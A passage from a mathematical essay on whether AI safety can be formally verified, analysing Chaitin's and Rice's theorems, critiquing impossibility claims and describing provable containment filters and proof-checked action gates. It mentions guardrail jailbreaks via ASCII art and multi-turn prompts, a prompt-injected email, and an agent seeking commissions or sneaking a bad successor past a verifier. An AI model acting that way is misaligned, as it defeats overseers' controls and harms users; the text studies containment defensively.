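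There are more strings of L + 1 bits than there are programs of L bits or fewer, so at least one of those strings has a complexity above L. Suppose there is exactly one. Then T could run all the short programs until they had output every other string, and prove by elimination that the remaining string has a complexity above L. Chaitin's theorem rules that out if T is consistent, so there must be at least two. The same reasoning then rules out exactly two, then three, and so on up to the total number of strings. But the strings can't all have a complexity above L, since one of them is a row of zeros. If T could prove its own consistency, it could follow this reasoning and derive a contradiction.

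Chaitin accepted the problem with his principle. In a 1992 paper that Salehi quotes at length, he noted that any axioms with infinitely many theorems must prove some of arbitrarily high complexity. He proposed two replacements. In the first, you may prove a theorem much more complex than your axioms, but you can't know that you have done so. In the second, which he called "totally unobjectionable", axioms of complexity N can't prove that a specific object has a complexity substantially greater than N. Salehi comments that the second only restates Chaitin's incompleteness theorem, and that the first follows from it and is far from the original principle.

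If the third premise means the second replacement, it's true, but then it applies only to theorems about the complexity of something.

### Can another measure save the principle?

In 2005 Calude and Jürgensen tried to rescue the original principle by changing how it weighs a theorem. Their measure subtracts the theorem's length from its complexity:

δ(x) = K(x) − length of x

Here K counts only programs that mark their own end. The two numbers for "n + 1 = 1 + n" grow together as n gets longer, so δ stays bounded. Calude and Jürgensen proved that for any sound system T with enough arithmetic, there is a constant N such that T proves no sentence x with δ(x) > N. They presented this as a proof of Chaitin's principle for a suitable measure of complexity.

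Suppose a theorem states that p, a program of 20 million incompressible bits, contains an even number of ones. Written in an efficient code, the theorem might be 20,001,000 bits long. Its complexity is at most that length plus a constant, so δ is at most the constant. If p were twice as long, the theorem's length and maximum complexity would both rise by 20 million bits, so the bound on δ would stay the same. If p were compressible, δ would be far below zero. Under the original principle, a theorem about a bigger program counted as more complex, but program size makes no difference in the repaired version. The repaired version therefore doesn't support the idea that T can't prove theorems about programs that contain more information than T's axioms.

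A more serious problem, which Grenet points out in *Acceptable Complexity Measures of Theorems*, is that the bound holds for every well-formed formula, including false and unprovable ones. Any program can print a text by containing it, but the program has to mark where the text ends. For an arbitrary string, that can take a number of extra bits that grows with the string's length. Formulas follow a grammar, so the program can mark the end with something that never occurs in a correct formula, such as "++". This marker always has the same length, so the complexity of a formula is at most its length plus a constant. For example, the bound holds both for the statement that p has an even number of ones and for the statement that it has an odd number.

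Salehi argues against the measure in another way, using the sentence "if 0 = 1, then φ", where φ is any sentence, however complex. Every formal system with ordinary logic proves this, since anything follows from a contradiction. It is only a few symbols longer than φ and has about the same complexity, so its δ is about the same. If some φ had a δ far above N, this theorem would also have a δ above N, which contradicts the bound. Salehi assumes that such sentences exist and concludes that δ fails. By Grenet's argument there aren't any, in which case the bound holds but excludes nothing. Either way, δ can't separate the statements that T proves from the ones it doesn't.

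The same difficulty affects another of Calude and Jürgensen's results, which they offered as evidence that incompleteness is widespread. They claimed that the probability that a true sentence of length n is provable tends to zero as n grows, while the probability that a sentence of length n is true stays above some positive number. They calculated these probabilities as shares of all texts of length n. But they also proved that the share of texts with a bounded δ shrinks to zero. If every formula has a bounded δ, the share of texts that are true sentences must shrink to zero too.

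Other measures do satisfy the original principle, but Salehi shows that they have to be rather strange. A contradiction proves everything, so "0 = 1" must weigh at least as much as every other sentence, despite being so short. If the measure takes only whole-number values, it can take only finitely many of them, so infinitely many different theories of arithmetic must have the same weight. One measure that works gives a set of axioms the weight 1 if it proves a chosen sentence V, and 0 if it doesn't. Axioms of weight 0 can never prove anything of weight 1, because they would then prove V too. But you have to know whether the axioms prove V before you can weigh them, and the weight has nothing to do with how many bits they contain.

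Porter (2021), in *Revisiting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, used results from Bienvenu and colleagues to look for a new way to vindicate Chaitin. He described the resulting statement as significantly weaker than a full instance of the principle.

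## Is "this AI is safe" one of the unprovable theorems?

"This AI is safe" is usually not one of the unprovable theorems. Chaitin's theorem rules out proofs that a particular string is complex. It would rule out proofs of safety only if any proof that a program is safe also proved that the program is complex. Some properties of programs, such as an extreme ability to predict, do imply complexity, but safety normally doesn't, because very simple programs can be safe too.

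### When is a property out of reach?

Let P be a property that a program may have, such as never setting a boiler above 80 degrees, and let L be the Chaitin limit of a formal system T. Suppose T proves this:

for every program p, if p has P, then K(p) > L

Then T can't prove that any specific program has P. If it could, combining the two theorems would give a proof in T that the program's complexity is above L, which Chaitin's theorem rules out.

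T doesn't even have to prove that link, provided the link is strong enough and T is sound. Take the search program from Chaitin's proof and make it look for theorems of the form "p has P". Its length is

b + s + j

where b is the length of the routine that searches the proofs of T, s is the number of bits needed to define P, and j is a few connecting bits. If T proves that some program has P, the search will find the first such proof and print the program it is about. That program's complexity is therefore at most b + s + j. So if every program with P is more complex than b + s + j, a sound T can't prove that any program has P.

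A property is unprovable in this way if it takes few bits to define but only very complex programs have it. The condition fails if even one simple program has the property.

A short program that meets a safety specification is often easy to find. Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, models a set of rules as a list of acceptable histories of inputs and actions, and points out that an agent which never acts can easily be shown to conform. Doing nothing isn't always safe, since a pacemaker program that does nothing may kill the patient. But a crude pacemaker program that works is still short, and the condition requires every program that meets the specification to be enormously complex.

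If the condition fails, there may still be safe programs that T can't prove safe. One example would be a program that holds a boiler at 60 degrees while it searches the theorems of T for a contradiction, and sets the boiler to maximum if it finds one. If T is consistent, this program is safe forever. But T can't prove that, because the proof would also establish T's own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. The program is little more than a proof checker with a loop around it, perhaps 30,000 bits long. Its safety is unprovable in T because of what it does, regardless of its length.

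### Legg's theorem about predictors

The best mathematical support for the fourth premise is Legg's 2006 theorem about programs that predict infinite sequences of bits. A predictor reads the bits so far and guesses the next one. It learns a sequence if it makes only a finite number of mistakes. Legg allows it unlimited time, memory and data, and considers only sequences that some program can generate. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that generates it.

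A simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. If a sequence consists of a million coin flips followed by endless zeros, a predictor that always guesses 0 makes about half a million mistakes and then none.

But every predictor also fails on some sequence that is hardly more complex than the predictor. Given a predictor p, you can write a program that runs p to predict the next bit, outputs the opposite bit, feeds that bit back to p, and repeats. Every prediction is then wrong. The program consists of p and a short routine, so the sequence has a complexity of at most K(p) + c, where c is the same for every predictor.

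Now let P_n be the set of predictors that can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits. If p belongs to P_n, the sequence built to defeat it must have a complexity greater than n, because p could learn it otherwise. Therefore

K(p) > n − c

Such predictors exist for every n. Legg builds one by storing the number of programs of up to n bits that generate infinite sequences. The predictor runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel until the stored number of them have produced enough bits, and then follows one that agrees with the data. The predictor takes only slightly more than n bits.

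Membership of P_n meets the condition for being unprovable. For n = 1,000,000, specifying n adds about 20 bits to the definition of P_n, while each predictor in P_n needs almost a million bits. So there is some number m such that, for every n above m, T can't prove that any particular program belongs to P_n. The proof uses the same search argument as before, with "p is in P_n" as the theorem to search for.

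Legg estimates m to be on the order of 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system and computer, but he doesn't show the calculation. The rough estimate of L for Peano arithmetic suggests a few tens of thousands. He also states the theorem for any consistent system, but his proof relies on soundness because it assumes whatever T proves about p is true. Consistency is enough if T can prove that members of P_n have a complexity above n − c.

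He then extends the result to reinforcement learners, which must predict future reward to choose actions that maximise it. He concludes that nobody can discover extremely powerful reinforcement learning algorithms by mathematics alone. Replacing "safe" with "extremely powerful" in the five-step argument would make its conclusion close to a theorem.

Even for power, the limit is narrower than it sounds. Some sequences of low complexity take extremely long to compute, and a member of P_n has to learn those too. In the same paper, Legg proves that one short predictor can learn every sequence whose nth bit, from some point on, takes fewer than 2^n steps to compute. That covers any sequence people are likely to generate, so mathematicians can prove quite a lot about capability. The limit concerns sequences that Legg describes as practically impossible to compute.

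His theorem doesn't stop T from proving other things about a predictor in P_1,000,000. If we add a final instruction that outputs 1 when the predictor's guess is 1 and 0 otherwise, T can easily prove that the new program never outputs anything except 0 or 1. The proof depends only on that instruction, so it doesn't matter that the rest of the program holds a million bits or that T can't prove how well it predicts.

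### Does the limit apply to compliance itself?

Some recent papers claim a limit of this kind for safety. In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) encodes each interaction as a separate string x containing an input, the system's output and a policy. For a self-driving car, the input might be the sensor readings, the output a braking command, and the policy a minimum stopping distance. The string complies if the output satisfies the policy for that input.

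Hasan assumes that compliance is fairly common. For some fixed number d and infinitely many lengths, at least one string in every 2^d complies. Since nearly all strings are incompressible, some compliant strings must then be very complex. His theorem says that for any sound T and any sufficiently large n, T proves no statement of this form:

x complies, and K(x) > n

From this he draws the corollary that no fixed formal verifier can certify all compliant instances whose complexity exceeds a given bound.

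The theorem is correct, but the words "x complies" add nothing to it. Chaitin's theorem already rules out a proof of "K(x) > n", so joining that statement to another claim with "and" can't produce a provable one. For example, "x = x, and K(x) > n" is unprovable even though T proves x = x for every string. The corollary keeps only the claim about compliance, without the "K(x) > n" that made the original statement unprovable.

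The corollary is false as stated. One counterexample is the policy under which a string x complies exactly when it contains an even number of ones. Half of all strings of any given length comply, so the policy meets Hasan's assumption with d = 1, yet Peano arithmetic can prove whether any particular string complies.

The same holds for every policy that a program can check, since Robinson arithmetic can prove the result of any computation that halts. *Robinson's Arithmetic*, a set of lecture notes, credits the general theorem to J. Barkley Rosser. A program can check a braking command against a stopping distance with a few lines of arithmetic on the recorded numbers, so every true case has a proof.

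Hasan's corollary does hold for some policies that no program can check. If the system outputs a program and the policy requires that program to run forever, no sound T can prove every true case. But the cause is undecidability, which affects short programs as well as long ones.

Hasan recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each output, so that the recipient only has to check the proof. This is good advice, but it conflicts with his corollary. By his definition, T certifies x when T's proof checker accepts a proof of "x complies", and the attached proof is such a proof. If some compliant x had no proof in T, his recommendation could not be followed for that x.

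Hasan credits *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) as a key inspiration. In it, Vassilev, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, asks whether guardrails can reliably stop users from getting a chatbot to produce forbidden material. His main theorem is that no checker can verify every truth related to the blocked prompts. He concludes that any policy will let some adversarial prompts through.

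As an example of such a truth, he gives "x is an adversarial prompt that the policy deems unacceptable". But his proof uses a different statement, "every algorithm that outputs x is of length > n", which is another way to write K(x) > n. He has therefore shown that a checker can't verify how complex some blocked prompts are. A guardrail can block a prompt without verifying its complexity. For example, a filter that blocks every prompt containing the word "bomb" will block infinitely many prompts whose complexity nobody can establish.

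Vassilev's proof also assumes that its search program can tell which prompts the policy blocks, which undermines his conclusion because a program that can do this is already a perfect guardrail for that policy. The search program needs this ability because it goes through every blocked prompt up to a certain length before it moves on to longer ones.

His version for real systems, which accept prompts only up to some maximum length, has another problem. In one of the two cases he considers, the supposed truth about x is false. He says the theorem still holds because the checker doesn't verify the statement, but a checker is supposed to reject false statements.

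People do get past real guardrails. Vassilev cites an attack that disguised a forbidden request with ASCII art, and another that led the model towards forbidden material over several turns. These attacks work because the guardrail can't detect everything the policy was meant to forbid. His advice to keep looking for new attacks and updating the rules makes sense with or without the theorem.

*Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. Any formal framework rich enough for a universal AI contains true statements that it can't prove, and so does any larger framework used to constrain the AI. The paper concludes that no finite hierarchy of control can therefore guarantee alignment. But Gödel's theorem shows only that some truths are unprovable. To reach the paper's conclusion, you also need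 to show that "this AI is aligned" is one of them.

### A filter that works for any program behind it

We can now build a direct counterexample to the fourth premise. Suppose an AI of any size, which we'll call the core, proposes settings for a boiler. A small, fixed filter sits between the core and the boiler and does the following:

1. read the core's proposal;
2. if the proposal is on the list of whole numbers from 0 to 80, send it to the boiler;
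3. if it isn't, or if no proposal arrives within a second, send 0.

The specification S says that every setting sent to the boiler is on the list. To prove that the system meets S, look at the two places where the filter sends something. In step 2, it has just checked that the setting is on the list. In step 3, it sends 0, which is also on the list. This proof doesn't mention how the core works, so it establishes a general theorem:

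for every core q and every sequence of sensor readings, each setting that the filter sends is on the list

Substituting a particular core of 20 million incompressible bits for q gives the theorem that this core, placed behind this filter, meets S. The theorem contains the whole core, so it holds about 20 million bits of information. Peano arithmetic still proves it, even though its axioms contain far fewer bits. The proof doesn't require establishing how complex the core is.

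If the core learns and grows to 20 billion bits, the same proof covers it, provided the core can't change the filter or reach the boiler some other way. Whether an AI that rewrites its own code would keep the filter intact is a separate problem.

Jilk calls this kind of filter a "deontological governor" because it applies rules to actions regardless of their consequences. His version also uses the history of inputs and actions, so it can allow an action in one context and block it in another. Without a governor, developers would have to prove the agent safe again after every change to its code, and for a learning agent the proof would have to cover everything the agent might perceive. They need to verify a governor only once, unless the sensors or the available actions change.

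Moon and Varshney (2026) did this for real software in *Containment Verification*. They modeled PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents from language models, in Dafny, a programming language with an automatic proof checker. Their model represents the AI as an empty procedure that may return any action of the permitted type. The proof therefore has to hold whatever action the AI chooses, and so for any AI.

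PocketFlow's interface allowed four kinds of action. Moon and Varshney proved that the agent could read files only inside one folder, could use only the tools on an approved list and couldn't exceed a set number of steps. Language models wrote the specification and the proofs, and Dafny checked each path through the program in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. Moon and Varshney tried the method on only two small agents. They also warn that the guarantee is weaker when the interface is broader. If the approved actions include running any command on the computer, a proof that the agent takes only approved actions rules out very little.

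A list of harmless settings may seem too restrictive for a useful AI. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, instead require the agent to prove that each action is acceptable before taking it. The agent works inside a program called the Airlock, which turns the contract into a precise statement that the contract will hold throughout the proposed action, whatever the outside world does within the limits of an agreed model and regardless of what the agent can't see. The Airlock carries out the action only if the agent supplies a proof of this statement and the proof passes.

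In their worked example, a travel agency's AI arranges a trip for a family. Under its contract, it may commit up to 2,000 euros, book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and send the passport only to the consulate. The AI tries to book an unrated hotel because the hotel pays the agency a commission. Later, an attacker emails it an instruction to send the passport to another address. The AI can't prove that either action complies with the contract, so the Airlock blocks both. The Airlock doesn't need to detect the commission or classify the email as an attack.

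Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's constraints hold for every agent, including a malicious one, under assumptions that don't concern the agent. This is the same kind of proof as the boiler filter's, but the contract allows a wider range of useful behaviour. A more capable agent may find proofs for actions that a weaker one couldn't justify, but it can't prove a false statement as long as the proof checker is sound.

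### What if human values are very complex?

Someone might accept all this for boilers and hotel bookings but object that real safety means following human values, which may take billions of bits to describe. The specification would then contain far more information than the axioms, so the proof would again seem impossible.

But those bits are part of the statement that T has to prove, so they don't have to come from the axioms. If the boiler filter had a list of permitted actions a billion bits long, with no pattern, the proof would still involve checking the same two places in the filter. The first sends only what is on the list, and the second sends a default that is also on the list. The theorem would take much longer to write down, but T wouldn't need any new axioms.

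Complex values also make the unprovability condition harder to meet. The condition requires every safe program to be more complex than b + s + j, where s is the number of bits needed to define safety. If that takes a billion bits, every safe program would have to hold more than a billion bits. But if a program can check actions against S, a safe AI could store S and consult it before each action, which would take about a billion bits plus a fairly short routine. The property in Legg's theorem was so hard to prove because it took very few bits to define and a great many to satisfy, whereas complex values raise both numbers.

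A specification S would be different if it required an AI to foresee every consequence of its actions, however hard to compute. It would then require capability as well as safety, because foresight of this kind is the predictive power that Legg's theorem is about. Only very complex programs could satisfy a short S of this sort, and T might then be unable to prove that any program satisfies it.

### Writing the specification and connecting it to the world

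The AI creators' limited information matters more when they write S, because they have to put every necessary bit into it or say exactly where to find it, and a proof can't supply what they leave out.

Tegmark (2014), in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that anyone knows how to write such a specification for a superintelligent AI. As a physicist, he treats everything as an arrangement of particles. Some goals can probably be defined precisely in those terms, such as maximising entropy, the universe's computing capacity or the share of matter in the form of human beings. But we have no reason to think that pursuing any of them would be good for us, or that humanity would survive it. People describe the goals they care about with words such as "meaningful" and "happy", which may have no exact physical definition.

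He also worries that an AI might learn that its goal makes no sense. Suppose people program an AI to maximise the number of human souls that go to heaven. It begins by encouraging compassion and church attendance, then concludes from studying humans that souls don't exist. No one could use a proof that the AI will always pursue this goal to predict what it will do next.

Specifications can also fail in more ordinary ways. In one test, Moon and Varshney gave a language model a template for safety properties that had no place for some of the things the agent could do. When the model could see the agent's code, it left part of the template blank. The safety property then required only that every item in an empty record be acceptable, which is trivially true. Dafny accepted the proof, which also passed three additional checks meant to catch bad specifications. The proof was valid, but that part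 of the agent's behaviour went unmonitored.

Even a well-written rule about actions may not produce the intended results. The boiler filter never sends a setting above 80, but the water can still get hotter than that if a valve sticks. Jilk separates verification, which establishes that an agent follows its rules, from validation, which establishes that following them leads to good outcomes. Working back from good outcomes to permitted actions requires a model of the world. Physics is incomplete, and small errors can grow quickly in chaotic systems. An AI that deals with people also needs a model of how they'll react, and psychology is much less reliable than physics.

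Jilk uses the rule "never kill a human" as an example. You could list the ways to kill someone, but the list would never be complete, and an AI with a reason to kill could look for a method that isn't on it. You could instead forbid the AI to cause anyone's death, but then you'd have to define "cause".

Jilk shows that a proof about an AI's intentions can establish too little to avoid these problems. Suppose an AI contains a component that can report either "I will choose a good action" or "I will choose a bad action", and the developers build the component to always report the first. They can easily prove that it behaves as specified. Its reports may influence the rest of the AI, but the proof doesn't cover what the rest does with them.

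Jilk concludes that we should stop talking about the safety of general AI as though certainty were possible. He is probably right about outcomes in the physical world, but his reasons do not depend on the AI holding more bits than its creators. They would apply equally to a very simple AI connected to a sufficiently complicated world.

Ciliberto and colleagues deal with this by stating their assumptions about the world separately. Each tool comes with a model of everything that might happen while it is in use, including changes the tool doesn't cause, and someone must be responsible for each model's accuracy. If a booking service charges a fee that its model leaves out, the family's trip can go over budget even though every proof was valid. Some requirements, such as a hotel being suitable for a family, can't be written as formulas. For these, the contract names an expert, which may be a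 particular AI model with a fixed prompt, and treats its verdict as true. The travel agency's AI can then prove that a hotel is rated at least 7, but it can't prove that the family will like it.

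## Could one verifier judge every possible successor?

No program can correctly judge every possible successor. A program that correctly judges every successor up to a given length must contain about as many bits as the longest of them, so a verifier with 10 million bits can't be right about every program of 20 million bits. The five-step argument depends on a limit of this kind, but this one applies only to a verifier that always answers and never makes a mistake. It doesn't apply to a verifier that may reject a program because it can't tell whether the program is safe.

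### From halting to safety

A universal verifier is one that answers correctly, safe or unsafe, for every program up to a given length. Suppose S forbids a program to set a boiler above 80 degrees, and V is a universal verifier for programs of up to n bits. Take any program p and build a new one around it:

1. run p in isolation, so that it can't reach the boiler;
2. if p stops, set the boiler to 100 degrees.

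The new program violates S exactly when p stops. If the extra instructions take w bits, V can determine, for every p of up to n − w bits, whether p ever stops.

With those answers you can find a string that none of these programs prints:

1. go through all programs of up to n − w bits, and use V to discard the ones that never stop;
2. run each of the others until it stops, and record its output;
3. print the first string, in order of length, that isn't among the outputs.

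The string's complexity is greater than n − w, because no program of that length or less prints it. But this procedure is a program that prints it. The procedure consists of V, the number n and some fixed instructions, so its length is at most K(V) + K(n) + c. Therefore

K(V) > n − K(n) − w − c

For n = 20 million, K(n) is at most about 35 bits. If w and c together take 10,000 bits, V must hold more than 19.98 million bits. Creators with 10 million bits can't have such a verifier, no matter how clever they are or how long they let it run.

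The bound is nearly exact, because Chaitin's trick of storing the number of programs that halt in order to work out which ones do also works for safety. A verifier can store u, the number of programs of up to n bits that violate S, run all programs of up to n bits in parallel until u of them have violated S, and declare the rest safe. This universal verifier needs about n bits, but there is no general method for finding u, and the wait for the last violation grows faster than any computable function of n.

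If n had no upper limit, V would need infinitely many bits. This is one way to see why no program can solve the halting problem.

### The halting probability

Chaitin packed the answers to all halting questions into a single number, the halting probability Ω. Choose a program by flipping a coin for each bit, on a computer whose programs mark their own ends. The probability that you get a program that stops is

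Ω = the sum of 2^(−length of p), over all programs p that stop

Suppose you know the first n binary digits of Ω and run all programs in parallel, adding 2^(−length) to a running total whenever one halts. Eventually the total reaches the number given by those n digits. After that, no other program of n bits or fewer can halt, because it would add at least 2^(−n) and push the total above Ω. The n digits are therefore enough to solve the halting problem for all programs of up to n bits, and they contain about n bits of algorithmic information.

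Chaitin proved that a formal system whose axioms hold N bits can settle at most N + c of these digits, where c is a constant, even if the digits are scattered along the expansion. If Peano arithmetic holds roughly 40,000 bits, as we assumed earlier, it leaves nearly all of the first million digits unsettled.

Axioms containing n bits of information can settle only about n binary digits of Ω. Yet a statement about one of those digits can be short. "The millionth digit of Ω is 1" needs only a few dozen bits beyond the definition of Ω. The limit is on how many such facts a system can settle in total, so it doesn't support the idea that a long theorem needs long axioms.

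### What a sound verifier misses

A verifier that makes no mistakes but sometimes fails to answer can be much smaller than the programs it accepts, as the proof for the boiler filter showed. It will still miss some safe programs. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, shows how to write one down. His setting is an AI assistant that submits programs to a gatekeeper, which lets a program run only if it finds evidence that a machine can check. Given any sound gatekeeper, build a program q that does the following:

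1. search for evidence that would make the gatekeeper accept q;
2. if the search succeeds, do the forbidden thing.

If the gatekeeper accepted q, q would do the forbidden thing, so the gatekeeper wouldn't be sound. A sound gatekeeper therefore never accepts q, which means the search goes on forever and q is safe because it does nothing. Since q consists of the gatekeeper's own code and a short routine, a sound gatekeeper of n bits never accepts a certain safe program of about n bits.

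How much a verifier misses depends on the kind of rule. With a prohibition, you can catch every violation by running the program and watching, but no method confirms every safe program. Pérez-Acle illustrates this with a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 and breaks the rule if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. The program is safe if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved. With a duty, such as "answer every request eventually", you can't in general confirm either compliance or violation. A program that has answered every request so far may never answer the next one, and a request that is still waiting may yet get an answer.

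With a time limit, the gatekeeper can answer all these questions by running the program for the whole period. Analyzing the code instead is not reliably faster. A program can run the gatekeeper on its own code and then do the opposite of the verdict, so any verdict that arrives early enough for the program to act on it is wrong. A gatekeeper that is always right must therefore run for about the whole time limit on some programs.

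These are worst cases. Pérez-Acle simulated 2.2 million random programs and found that the difficulty comes from programs built to cause it and hardly shows up in typical ones. This is somewhat reassuring for random code, but less so for an AI that has a reason to get a bad successor past its verifier.

### Rice's theorem and containment

Rice's theorem (1953) extends the halting result to nearly every question about what programs do. If a property depends only on the answers a program gives to its inputs, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no algorithm can decide for every program whether that program has the property.

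The proof uses the same construction as the boiler example. Suppose a program that never answers anything lacks the property. We choose a program q that has it and, for any program p, build a program that runs p and then behaves like q if p stops. This new program has the property exactly when p stops, so a verifier that could decide the property could also decide whether p stops. (If the silent program has the property, we choose a q that lacks it.) The construction adds a fixed number of bits, so the lower bound of about n bits holds for a universal verifier of any such property.

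In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply this kind of reasoning to AI far more intelligent than people. They imagine a function Harm(R, D) that decides whether program R will harm humans, given D as the state of the world. Then they build a program that runs an arbitrary computation and harms humans if the computation stops. A working Harm function would solve the halting problem, so it can't exist.

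To extend the argument from arbitrary programs to a superintelligence, they assume that it can simulate any program, that its inputs can include any program, and that it can perform at least one operation that harms humans. Under those assumptions, it acts as an interpreter that executes any program it receives, including a harmful one. But a program can simulate another without carrying out its actions. If the core behind the boiler filter simulates a program that sets the temperature to 100, the boiler still receives nothing above 80.

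Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable only if some control strategy stops it when harm is predictable and lets it act otherwise. A box that lets nothing out would fail this test because it also blocks harmless actions. Their theorem rules out a control that blocks all harmful actions and nothing else. Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, takes it to mean that no strategy can guarantee that an AI never acts harmfully. This much stronger claim doesn't follow, because the guarantee is easy to give if the strategy can block harmless actions as well.

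They also considered the reply that engineers routinely verify programs by limiting themselves to certain kinds of program. They rejected it because, they argued, a superintelligence will be written in a language that can express any computation and will take the state of the world as input. But many easily checked programs are written in such languages, and the boiler filter's proof holds for every input.

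Alfonseca and colleagues compared judging a superintelligence with recognising "busy beavers", very small programs that write as many symbols as possible before they stop. No algorithm can recognise busy beavers of every size. They reported that about 40 machines with five working states were still unresolved, and argued that a superintelligence must be harder to judge than these. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled every five-state case, with a computer-checked proof that any such machine that stops does so within 47,176,870 steps. People have therefore resolved one finite class completely, although the general problem remains undecidable.

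### Does the theorem apply to machines or only to what they compute?

Alfonseca and colleagues state Rice's theorem too broadly, as covering any non-trivial property of a machine. Having 12 internal states is a non-trivial property, since it is true of some machines and false of others, but you can decide it by counting. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, bases his reply on the distinction between semantic traits, which depend only on what a machine computes, and syntactic traits, which also depend on how it computes. Rice's theorem covers only semantic traits.

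He grants that containment, as Alfonseca and colleagues define it, is semantic and therefore undecidable, but he thinks a better definition would be syntactic. A machine might write a secret in its memory and erase it before giving a harmless answer, and anyone watching the memory would have learned the secret. He argues similarly that a machine that always reaches the right decision too late shouldn't count as moral, since a self-driving bus full of children may have less than a second to choose where to steer. If these traits are syntactic, Rice's theorem doesn't settle whether they are decidable.

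Fox is right about the theorem, but changing the definition doesn't remove the difficulty. Consider a machine that receives an input of m characters, simulates some program p for m steps, and does harm if p has stopped by then. Otherwise it gives a harmless answer. The machine is reasonably fast on every input, so a time limit that grows with the input wouldn't exclude it, yet it is harmless on all inputs only if p never stops. Banning secrets in memory doesn't help either if the simulation records its work in a form that reveals nothing, such as rows of tally marks. A verifier that could judge every such machine would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible, and this argument doesn't rely on Rice's theorem.

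### Does self-modification make things worse?

The discussion so far has assumed that the program being judged does not change. Gumbau Mezquita's 2026 impossibility paper has one argument for fixed systems and another for systems that change.

For fixed systems, the paper applies Rice's and Gödel's theorems to unlimited inputs and Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem to finite ones. Trakhtenbrot proved that no program can list all the sentences that are true in every finite structure, so no program can decide whether a given sentence is one of them. An example of such a sentence is "If everyone in a group writes one letter to someone in the group, and nobody receives two, then everybody receives one." It's true of every finite group but can fail in an infinite one, where person 1 writes to person 2, person 2 to person 3, and so on, leaving person 1 without a letter.

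In the paper, each structure stands for a possible configuration of hardware and surroundings. You can in principle check any one structure by exhaustive search, but no algorithm can decide every safety claim about all of them at once. This is correct, but particular claims can still be proven, such as the theorem about the boiler filter.

The argument about change begins with a rule Φ that takes a program's code and returns its successor's code. Safety is a property of what a program computes, and the paper assumes that a silent program, one that never answers, is unsafe. It also assumes that programs with the same behaviour have successors with the same behaviour, though real systems that rewrite their own code often wouldn't meet this condition. Φ is "disruptive" if the silent program's successor is unsafe and at least one safe program has an unsafe successor.

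The main theorem is that, if Φ is disruptive, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its successor has the same status, safe or unsafe. This follows from Rice's theorem because keeping the same status is a property of what a program computes, and the silent program has this property while the safe program with the unsafe successor lacks it.

Gumbau Mezquita draws two conclusions from this, but neither follows. The first is that no algorithm can tell you whether a system's successor will be safe, even if you know that the current system is. The second is that lasting certification is possible only for a system whose behaviour has stopped evolving.

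The paper's own example contradicts the first conclusion. In it, a program is safe if it returns an output for every input, and Φ turns each program into one that returns an output only for the input 0. If the current program is safe, its successor is always unsafe, so an algorithm that always outputs "unsafe" is always right. The theorem covers all programs, and the difficulty in its proof comes from programs whose safety is unknown. That difficulty disappears once we know the current program is safe.

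A small example is enough to refute the second. Let "safe" again mean answering every input, this time with a whole number, and let Φ work as follows:

1. give the current program the input 0;
2. if its answer is even, the successor gives the same answers as the current program plus 2;
3. otherwise, the successor never answers anything.

This Φ is disruptive because it gives a silent successor both to a program that always answers 1 and to the silent program. If the starting program always answers 0, its first successor always answers 2, the next always answers 4, the next 6, and so on without end. Each version behaves differently from the one before, and a two-line induction proves that all of them are safe.

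That example is only a counter, but the theorem also fails to cover a more serious system. Suppose an AI adopts a new version only if it comes with a safety proof that passes a check, and otherwise stays as it is. If the proof system is sound, no safe program ever gets an unsafe successor, so the rule is not disruptive and the theorem does not apply. Safety is then an invariant, a property that holds at the start and that every permitted change preserves. The system can keep changing as long as it finds successors with proofs.

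Gumbau Mezquita comes close to granting this, accepting that the theorem may not apply if Φ is restricted to a small, fixed set of permitted changes, though this would allow less self-improvement. But the set needn't be small, since the boiler filter could have any of infinitely many different cores behind it. Gumbau Mezquita also objects that nobody can compute a certificate before the change, when someone has to decide whether to permit it. No method can do so for every successor, but a particular successor's code exists before it takes control, and checking a finished proof always ends.

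The paper also considers verifiers that observe a system's behaviour on a finite set of inputs. It rightly warns that a system can behave well on those inputs and badly on all others, and can adjust at each step if the set grows. But a verifier can also read the code, and a finite proof about a loop covers every input the loop will ever receive, so the paper is wrong to claim that any verifier that finishes must be limited in this way.

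*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) also treats safety under self-modification as a relation between an agent and a proposed change, and uses self-referential programs like Pérez-Acle's to find limits on checking that safety. A separate difficulty, which comes from Löb's theorem, is whether an AI can trust the proofs its successors will rely on.

### Choosing programs that are easy to judge

The undecidability results apply to a verifier that must judge any program it is given, but a builder, or an AI that builds its own successor, can choose which program to write.

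One commenter made this point in an online exchange about self-modifying AI. He described a program with a record of the state of the world, a measure of how well things are going and a procedure for choosing actions. The AI wants to replace that procedure, but only if, after some finite time, the new one always does better than the old one would have done. For arbitrary replacements this is probably undecidable. But the AI can pick a replacement that a fairly weak method can handle:

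1. divide all possible states of the world into a finite number of pieces;
2. draw an arrow from one piece to another if any state in the first can lead to any state in the second;
3. reason about the pieces and arrows instead of the real states.

The pieces and arrows form a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states, and a program can answer questions like this one about it by checking the possibilities. The arrows include every move that happens, though they may also include some that never do.

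For the boiler, the pieces might be water temperatures below 70 degrees, from 70 to 80, and above 80. If the arrows describe the boiler correctly and no chain of them leads from the starting piece to the last one, the water never gets above 80. Suppose a controller heats the water only while it is below 75, and a single burst of heat adds at most 2 degrees. This controller is safe, but the verifier rejects it. Some states in the middle piece allow heating and others are within 2 degrees of the limit, so a method that looks only at whole pieces has to draw an arrow from the middle piece to the last. If you split the middle piece at 75 and have the controller check the temperature before each burst, the arrow disappears and the verifier accepts the controller.

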